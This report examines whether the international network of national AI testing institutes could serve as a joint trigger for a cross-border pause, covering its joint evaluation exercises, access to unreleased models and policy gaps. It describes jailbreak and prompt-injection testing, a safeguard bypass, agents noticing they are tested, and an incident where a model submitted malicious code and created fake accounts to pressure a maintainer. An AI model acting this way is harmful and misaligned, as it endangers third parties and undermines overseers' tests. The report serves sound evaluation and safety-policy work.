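# The international network of national AI institutes as a joint trigger for a cross-border pause

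## What the network is and what a joint pause trigger would need

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten government bodies that test advanced AI or study its risks. Nine belong to national governments (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia) and the tenth to the European Union. They launched the group in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. Members exchange information on how to test AI models, and they write guidance for other testers. They have also run tests together three times.

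The network cannot give companies orders, and it has never asked for that power. But it brings government testers from several countries into regular contact. Although it wasn't built for this purpose, that makes it a natural candidate to announce that work on the most advanced AI has become too dangerous to continue for now, and to get companies in several countries to stop. In this report, a "pause declaration" is that announcement, and a "trigger" is the whole arrangement, from the first evidence to the moment the companies stop.

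### Why governments built institutes

The first institutes date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government announced an AI Safety Institute on 2 November to evaluate the risks of frontier models (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*, 2026). The United States announced its own at around the same time. According to TIME, both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge the safety of cutting-edge models themselves.

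The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. Testers give it tasks, such as finding a security hole in a program, or make requests it ought to refuse, and then score its answers. In the week of the San Francisco launch, the American and British institutes shared early findings from their pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

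*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and international cooperation. The Japanese and American institutes helped develop voluntary procedures for companies, while the EU's office set standards that fed into regulation. Most of the institutes, then, resemble laboratories more than regulators. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, identifies this as a weakness because their influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation.

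### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link these bodies. The UK government presented the deal as a way to align work on research, standards and testing. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network and listed possible steps, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and building evaluations together. They did not address what governments would do with an alarming result.

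The signatories and the eventual members differ slightly. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, and *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described them as potential members, but neither was among the founders in November. Kenya joined without having signed, and China neither signed nor joined. TIME called China's absence notable, and reported that on the Wednesday of the San Francisco meeting the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1. This absence matters more for a pause than for a scientific forum, because a developer outside the member countries could keep working while developers inside them stopped.

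In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a "forum" for technical expertise and named four areas of work:

- Research: studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing: working towards common best practices, which might include joint exercises and the exchange of results from members' own evaluations.
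- Guidance: finding shared approaches to matters such as interpreting tests.
- Inclusion: giving countries in every region, at every level of development, access to information and technical tools.

Each of the four items carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Guidance looks modest but comes closest to what a trigger needs, because two institutes that interpret the same test result differently will not sign the same declaration.

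The United States became the network's chair. According to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, members still had to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, but they had agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have. Two of these, "actionable" and "reproducible", would suit a trigger well.

Politicians and executives at the meeting went further than the documents. TIME quoted Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, as saying, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a panel that testing of advanced AI should be mandatory, but that governments would have to be careful about how they did it. The mission statement contains no rule against releasing dangerous models and none requiring testing.

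### Dropping "safety"

Members then removed "safety" from the network's name when they met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They also made the United Kingdom Network Coordinator. The UK government's release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, explained the name change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The release is mostly about trust, adoption and the science of measurement, and does not contain the word "risk".

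The trade press article *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described this name change as part of a pattern. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later.

Commentators disagreed about how much those two renamings meant. The newsletter Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* welcomed the British one as a sensible way to continue the same work under a less polarising label. Carvao (2025) saw the American one as a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, grants that each renaming had its own cause but finds that both moved away from checking for catastrophic risk before deployment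 as the main public purpose.

An institute's name is weak evidence of what it does. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment, which is central to what a safety institute was supposed to do. What the network's members have produced is better evidence than the network's name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who holds which role in shared evaluations, found three published joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none after that. The United States took no part in the third.

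*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes from the American retreat from joint testing that the network has "frayed" and that its coordinating function is "increasingly nominal". That seems too strong for the network as a whole, since CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to the list of evaluation practices that members published in February 2026. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI aims for technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will keep advocating for US interests. A government with those aims may well find common test methods useful, but it seems less likely to accept a joint decision to halt its own companies.

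In the February list, the members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute UK AISI, records that they left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to harm in the world. A pause declaration would almost certainly need one, because a score is a reason to stop only if somebody can explain what disaster it points to.

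Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference. They had just completed their first best practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is meant for third-party evaluators and covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. The members' next subject is AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

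In November 2026, governments had a new chance to give the network a larger role when nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories recognise the network's role in making evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions. They also discuss rapid alert systems and collective responses to emerging threats, but assign neither to the network. Of the network's national members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed.

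### What a pause would stop

"Pausing AI" can mean pausing training, internal use or release. Training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Internal use is when the developer's own staff use a model before, or instead of, selling it. They may run many copies at once to write software or help build the next model. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through a service that the developer can switch off or as a downloadable file that nobody can recall.

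Halting only one of release, internal use or training lets the others continue. If a developer only postpones release, criminals cannot rent the model, but every copy inside the company keeps working. If it also stops internal use, it can still train a stronger successor. If it stops only training, the existing model remains as dangerous as before. Outsiders can easily notice a release, but training and internal use happen in data centres they cannot access.

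In a hypothetical case, Country A's institute is testing an unreleased model built by a developer in Country B. In the second week, the testers find that the model, working alone with ordinary tools, can break into replicas of electricity grid control systems, which no earlier model could do. The developer plans to release the model in six weeks. Its engineers already use thousands of copies to write code, and the developer has begun training a successor.

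Postponing the release would keep customers with bad intentions from using the model. But if the worry is that the model might attack something without being asked, or be stolen, then the copies already running in Country B are part of the danger, and the successor may be worse. A declaration that called only for "a pause" would let the developer choose the cheapest kind, even if it didn't address the danger.

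### The parts of a trigger

Country A's testers need access to the model before any of this can happen. Pre-release access, an institute's chance to examine a model before its release, usually depends on the developer's goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's institute has no legal power to compel it. They also report that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, which interrupted access for 17 days. If Country B's government had made a similar request in the invented case and maintained it for longer, Country A might not have learned of the grid attacks until after release.

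One institute's result is a good reason to test again, but a poor basis for asking several governments to stop part of an industry, because the test might be faulty. Other institutes would have to repeat the test, or run one they accept as equivalent, and get much the same result. To do that, they would need to know what Country A's testers did, and some of those details amount to instructions for attacking a power grid. Canada's institute addressed this problem in a piece for the network, which argued for openness about aims and methods but for withholding details that others could misuse.

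The institutes would also have to agree in advance on what result counts as dangerous. Otherwise they would be arguing over the threshold after the result arrived, shortly before a planned release and with a lot of money at stake. France's institute has given similar advice to evaluators with few resources, recommending that they first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step.

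Suppose that six institutes confirm the finding, two get a weaker result and two lack the staff to run the test. Whether the network declares a pause then depends on a decision rule that sets how many institutes must agree and which ones. The network has published no such rule. Requiring agreement from Country B's own institute would give Country B a veto over any finding against its own developer, but not requiring it would let Country B say that foreigners are trying to shut down its industry.

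A declaration would not bind anybody by itself, either. The developer trains its models in Country B, under Country B's law, so its home government has the most direct power over it. For a pause to follow, either that government must order it or the developer must have promised beforehand to respect a declaration. Such a promise could be a conditional commitment to stop if a stated event occurs or if named rivals stop too. The developers among the Paris signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", but they did not promise to use them when the institutes call for it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

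The best argument for a joint trigger is that it could stop all the competing developers at once. Country B's government could act alone if its law allows, ordering a halt on the strength of its own institute's tests, without the network or a vote. But that would give the developer's competitors, some in Country A and perhaps some in a Country C, time to catch up. They may be weeks away from a model with the same ability, in which case the power grids would be hardly any safer. In a joint pause, each developer will want to know that the others really have stopped, and a rival's press release is weak evidence. The last part of the trigger is therefore verification, which means checking from outside that a developer has done what it promised. It is fairly easy to check that a model has not been released. To check that the thousands of copies at work in Country B have stopped, or that the half-trained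 successor is no longer being trained, somebody would need a way to see inside the company or its data centres.

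## What the joint testing exercises measured

Members of the network ran three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test together. They practised testing the same model and getting roughly the same answer, which a shared finding of danger would depend on. They mostly chose models that anybody could download, and they never said which score would have worried them. Still, the exercises are the best public evidence on whether institutes in different countries can agree about a model. The institutes sometimes agreed, though usually only after comparing code, records and definitions.

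### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot joint test in October and November 2024, in time to discuss it at the network's launch. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released for download. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they met weekly and used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. They knew models had probably become too good at these benchmarks for the scores to mean much, but they wanted to study the testing procedure.

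One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school math word problems. The American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model got 89.9% right in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, so it gave almost three times as many wrong answers in Singapore's. The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed different amounts of text for the working. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and Britain's stood at 94.8%.

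Debugging could not remove the gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The test is scored by F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct one, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. A model scores well only if its answer omits few of the correct words and adds few others. Britain's institute got 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American one 82.7. This time the teams had written different instructions on purpose. The British and Singaporean teams kept theirs basic, while the Americans wrote detailed ones, had the model reason step by step and spent extra time adapting the wording to the benchmark.

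The testers' choices alone produced a gap of more than nine points on the same model. In a test of a dangerous ability, the institute that tries hardest will tend to get the most alarming score. An institute whose government would rather not hear bad news could get a reassuring score just by stopping early.

Only the Americans ran the remaining benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and they relied on native speakers in the next exercise.

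### Refusals in ten languages

In that exercise, nine members studied whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. They presented the exercise in Paris in February 2025 and published a full report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reissues that report. The members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, tricks meant to make a model ignore its rules, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

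Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. Another AI model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language marked it too, with the human verdict counting if the two disagreed. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The testers named both models but did not reveal which was which. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

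The judge was an unreliable substitute for human graders. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and the rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations, but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human grader rejected it.

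Human graders can also legitimately disagree. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to tempt the models into infringing copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, on which Canadian copyright expired in 2016. An institute in a country with a longer copyright term could fail an answer that Canada's would pass, and both grades would be correct. Such disagreements should be rarer for the dangers that might justify a pause, because breaking into a power grid is a crime almost everywhere. But Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language, and recommends setting the grading criteria beforehand.

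### Agents that leak and defraud

By July 2025 the same nine members had moved on to testing agents that use tools such as email or a web browser. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the largest exercise the members had run. Singapore's institute led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the half on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's half, two models worked as agents in nine languages, on about 1,500 tasks and with about 1,200 simulated tools. The testers called them Model A and Model B, and said only that one was downloadable and the other was not. The tasks came in three kinds:

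- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as inventing a false identity and applying for a social security number with it.
- An ordinary user asks for something harmless, but a web page or message that the agent reads on the way contains planted instructions from an attacker (a "prompt injection").
- An ordinary user asks for something harmless and nobody interferes.

Model A passed about 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the earlier language exercise, some combinations of model and type of harm had reached about 99%. UK AISI takes the drop between the two exercises as a hint that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but warns that the exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

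These pass rates are hard to interpret, because an agent could fail either by doing harm or by doing the task badly. In harmless tasks, where passing meant doing the job properly, agents working in English failed about 30% of the time for technical reasons. Overall pass rates also hide differences between kinds of task. In Hindi, Model B's overall pass rate was 26%, but it passed only 11% of the tasks with planted instructions, compared with 61% for Model A. France's institute concluded that testers should look at each kind of task separately.

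Canada's institute found that when agents went along with a harmful request, they often completed it in English but often got only partway in Farsi, because they were worse at using the translated tools. The Canadian testers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A good safety score may therefore reflect only that a model is not yet able to do the harm, and it may not hold for the next version.

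The testers also tried two models as judges of the agents' runs, and both did worse than the judge of the chat answers. They disagreed with the human graders on about 23% and 28% of the runs and were too lenient in most languages. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the task as harmless. In other tasks, an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed the agent because it had already begun to help, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

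Two institutes changed the test set-up. France's institute rewrote the judge's instructions, which had required it to determine whether each task was malicious. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious, so this step only added a possible source of error. South Korea's varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and saw no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones. One large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud, but the testers suspected that the judge had mislabelled some of the answers.

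Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. The agent with the false identity completed the application, then wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly. At least seven such cases occurred in English across the two models. The count is small, but it includes only cases where the agent mentioned the simulation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

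### Agents that break into computers

The cybersecurity half came closest to measuring a danger that might justify a pause. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presented the tests as part of a wider effort to improve methods. The agents had to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by, for instance, breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. The Intercode benchmark had 79 of these puzzles, and Cybench had 40 harder, professional-level ones.

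Two downloadable models, Model E and Model F, each tried every puzzle ten times. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in about 57% and 8%. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect on the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and changes to the instructions had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.

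When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more different actions, but its average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, presumably by mistake.) The models may have responded differently because the testers ran Model F with two further settings that restrict unlikely words, and left Model E almost unrestricted.

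They also doubled the amount of text each agent could read and write in an attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but this barely helped. On Cybench, Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. In more than half of all its attempts, its reasoning was almost the same from one step to the next. Model F tended to give up instead.

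Other failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode puzzle directed the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error alone ruined four out of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or no internet connection, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Most of those puzzles could still be solved another way, but the scores probably understate the models' abilities.

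The results also depend on how success is counted. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39. An institute that reports the average success rate would describe these runs very differently from one that reports whether the model ever succeeded. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10% and k = 10, that is about 65%. For an attack on a power grid, the chance of at least one success seems the better measure, since an attacker who fails can usually try again.

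### The missing American institute

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not on the published participant lists for the later exercises. Vij and colleagues name Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the same nine, as does UK AISI's account of the agent exercise.

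Two institutes nevertheless give the number of participants as ten. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part, and Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) refers to "9 other members" in the agent exercise. The most likely explanation is that both counted the network's members rather than the participants. The testers did use an American version of Cybench, with agents that CAISI had built, so the American institute contributed at least some software.

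None of these sources explains the absence, and it did not end cooperation. CAISI and UK AISI have written a joint paper on how to analyse the records of a test, and the network's written guidance draws heavily on a NIST draft. But there is no public record of the American institute running the same test as its partners since November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. If the other nine members found one of these companies' models dangerous, they would have no recent shared results to show whether American testers get similar scores from similar tests of agents, and the company could use that gap to dispute the finding.

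### Korea and Singapore test the same agents

The clearest measurement of how much two institutes can differ comes from a smaller test that South Korea and Singapore ran by themselves and published in January 2026. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data when no attacker is involved, during ordinary office tasks such as registering a new employee or answering a customer who wants a refund. The testers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions for each task, some about correctness and some about safety, and tried to keep them factual. For example, one condition could be that no email contained a password-like access key.

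The institutes agreed on 11 scenarios and three models. The letters A, B and C here stand for a large closed model, a large downloadable one and a small downloadable one, and have nothing to do with the letters in the earlier exercise. Each institute ran every scenario ten times per model on its own computers. As the results in Singapore AISI's account show, they put the models in the same order but got very different numbers:

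| Result | Model | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every condition | A | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| | B | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| | C | 2.1% | 0% |
| Runs that met every safety condition | A | 56.9% | 34.5% |
| | B | 35.5% | 13.5% |
| | C | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Safety conditions met, over all runs | A | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| | B | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| | C | 63.5% | 59.6% |

If the two governments had agreed in advance to object to any agent that got everything right in fewer than a quarter of its runs, Singapore would have cleared Model A and South Korea would have objected to it, without either institute making an obvious mistake. The institutes attributed the difference in their results to the set-up and the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds it information. For instance, each had built its own simulated customer or colleague for the agent to talk to.

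The gap looks so large partly because a run counts as perfect only if it meets all its conditions. On single safety conditions, Model A did almost as well in South Korea as in Singapore, 79% against 84%, and on single correctness conditions the figures were 73% and 85%. With ten independent conditions, a model that meets each one 85% of the time gets a perfect run about 20% of the time, while a model that meets each one 75% of the time gets one less than 6% of the time. Real conditions are not independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but a strict pass mark can make a modest difference between two laboratories look like a contradiction.

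Model C's safety scores were similar in South Korea (60%) and Singapore (64%), but the South Korean score is based on only 47 conditions, compared with 293 for Singapore. In South Korea, 82% of the safety conditions never came into play because the agent failed before reaching a step where it might have leaked something, such as sending an email that could contain a password. In Singapore, the figure was 26%.

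Both institutes had people recheck a tenth of the runs, and at each institute the reviewers disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety verdicts. The grading had many errors, but they were equally common in both countries, so they are probably not the main reason the scores differed.

### From exercises to written guidance

The members published a list of advice in February 2026, and much of it seems to respond to the exercises. According to UK AISI, they agreed that testers should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical one, which would have explained the gap on SQuAD2.0 in advance. They also agreed that testers should check their results for faults even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts, and should state how uncertain they are. Reports should have headline findings that policymakers can understand, since a government would depend on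 them if it had to decide quickly about a pause.

The joint testing exercises left several questions open, including what to test first, how much to share, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system (a model together with the application around it) instead of the model alone. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses the last question, on the grounds that people mostly use applications and encounter the risks there.

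The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then published its first full guidance document in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) begins by advising testers to write down why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and explain why the chosen questions measure it. It then distinguishes between grading answers and getting them from the model, which the earlier exercises had not done. To keep results comparable, testers should always grade with the same criteria and the same judge, but they may vary how they get the answers. If they want to know what a model can do at its best, giving every model identical instructions may hide the ability of some.

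The guidance is sensible, but two institutes looking for a model's best performance may follow it faithfully, write different instructions and get scores nine points apart, as the British and American teams did in 2024. To reach a joint finding, they would also need to agree on how long to keep trying, or on a rule that the highest properly documented score counts.

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers do it by adjusting instructions and settings and checking the results. If they make these adjustments using the same questions that produce the final score, the score may reflect how well they have fitted the test. In the guidance, the members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three separate groups: a handful to inspect by hand and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for adjustments and 20–30% kept unseen until the end.

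The members want testers to save all of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the company that ran it, the code and the settings. The pilot shows why, since the three teams found the cause of their disagreement on GSM8K because they could read each other's logs. The advice on debugging covers models that cheat, for example by finding the solutions online, and models that behave differently because they detect a test. The members add that a model may have noticed a test even if it doesn't say so.

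Much of what a trigger would need is outside the document's scope. It covers automated tests of models, mostly of what they know and can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave on its own, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. The members say they may cover these areas later, and according to UK AISI they will start with agents. For now, if Country A's institute found that an agent could attack a power grid, the guidance would help it keep good records but not decide what the finding meant.

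Members' own papers fill a few of the gaps. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends varying the amount of detail with the audience. The public should get the least, and developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the network's members, fall in between and could receive sensitive results through secure channels. A joint finding about hacking or biological weapons would require sharing at this middle level, since the other institutes could not check it from a press release.

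The Canadian paper also includes a warning about small samples. If a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, its score on a fresh set of similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%. If the danger threshold were 85%, the test could not show whether the model had crossed it. The institutes would need a longer test or a rule for doubtful cases.

France's institute advises testers to tie each test to a decision and establish who will make it. It also recommends starting with a quick test and going deeper only if the results justify it. For a pause, this would mean a quick screening test that many institutes could run, followed by a more demanding one for models that look dangerous. None of the three joint exercises worked this way, because no decision depended on them.

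### How much the exercises could support

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim of the agent exercise as better testing, "not ranking models", and the institutes hid the models' names. Hiding the names was reasonable for research on methods, but a government cannot use anonymous results to ask a company to stop work on a particular model. The models were also already available, most of them for download. If one had turned out to be dangerous, it would have been too late to postpone its release and, if it was downloadable, too late to withdraw it.

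The exercises are mixed but not discouraging evidence that institutes can reach a common finding. On GSM8K, the teams narrowed a gap of more than six points to less than two by comparing their work. This took weekly meetings over a month or two, even though the benchmark was public and no company objected. A finding about grid attacks would involve agents, secret material and a release date. The only comparable figures on agents, from South Korea and Singapore, were still far apart when the two institutes published them.

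The tests in Singapore and South Korea did rank the models in the same order, which suggests a partial remedy. Each institute could test a well-known older model alongside the new one and report how much worse the new one is, instead of setting a fixed score as the danger line. Differences in software would then affect both models, and some of them would cancel out. However, Model A had fully safe runs 1.6 times as often as Model B in Singapore and 2.6 times as often in South Korea. The comparison would help show whether a new model is worse, but the institutes would still have to align their set-ups before they could say by how much.

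A fourth exercise could test whether following the guidance brings members' scores closer together, but the network has not published one. Since July 2025 its members have produced guidance, papers and the test by South Korea and Singapore, but they have not yet repeated a joint test for this purpose.

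## Who lets the institutes test unreleased models

The institutes mostly chose publicly downloadable models for the joint exercises, so they needed no one's permission to test them. A pause declaration would more likely concern an unreleased model, which an institute can test only if the developer provides it. Events in September 2026 showed that the American government could also obstruct such testing.

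### What a developer shares

Britain's institute receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as Shepparton News noted. So a developer can choose which models to share and can stop sharing them.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the American government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Government testers can then measure what the models can do and try to break the safeguards. Anthropic also promises staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

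In this promise, Anthropic sets no minimum testing period and does not say who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. It also promises access only before "broad release", so it could use a model internally, as in the hypothetical power-grid case, or give it to selected customers before any government tester sees it.

How much an institute can learn also depends on which version of a model it gets. Developers normally add filters that block requests for help with hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the British institute can have these filters switched off because it is a trusted testing partner. A tester who must leave them on learns how well the filters work, but may never find out what the model could do for someone who got past them.

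Of the network's members, only the United States and the United Kingdom have well-documented access to unreleased frontier models. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with American agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years. Leading developers have also let the British institute test models before release, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office has some legal power to demand access, but most of the other members seem to depend on what these institutes tell them. In April 2026, the British institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Afterwards Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Their interest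 was presumably greater because they could not test the model themselves.

### What an institute can pass on

An institute that finds something dangerous can send the other members a warning, its test records, or both. A warning is quick, but the others have to take it on trust. Records let them look for mistakes, as the teams in the 2024 pilot did. To repeat the test, the other institutes need access to the model, which only the developer can give. If a joint finding required six institutes to confirm a result, the developer would have to give all six access.

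An institute may need the developer's consent even to pass on records, since they can contain trade secrets. Anthropic's published promises to the American government do not cover whether CAISI may share what it learns with foreign institutes. The network's mission statement leaves that choice to each member. The American and British institutes both already had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they compared findings on it in 2024.

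Deep access can reveal alignment failures. In a July 2026 test, the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle in a simulated network, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). The maintainer's side refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

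The institute had turned on internet access and switched off the hacking filters, so an ordinary customer could not have run the same test. It also ran the test after release. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June, seven weeks before the institute noticed the behaviour on 28 July. Under an agreement that covered only the weeks before release, the institute would have missed the behaviour.

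It is unclear whether the institute warned the other members of the network. It publicly reported telling GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR. Its public account mentions no other member, though it may have told some privately. The others could read about the incident from 4 August, when the institute published its report, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A week's delay hardly matters for research, but it would matter if the same model were already running in thousands of copies. The members could shorten the delay without sharing any models by agreeing to alert each other within a day of a serious finding.

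Access to several developers' models helped with the follow-up, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies. An institute needs this kind of comparison before it can call for an industry-wide pause, because a fault in one company's model might only justify stopping that company.

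### How Washington restricted access

The first interruption came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

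The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the weakness could have let the model assist with cyberattacks. Anthropic considered it minor and said the method had unlocked only routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

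One government halted the general release of a frontier model for 18 days, acting without the network and based on a disputed finding. This is probably the closest thing to an enforced pause so far, although it did not stop Anthropic from training new models. It also showed how easily foreign testers could lose access. The order would have shut out British testers too, as foreign nationals, unless the government had made an exception.

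According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration began deciding in July which companies and other bodies could access the newest American models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

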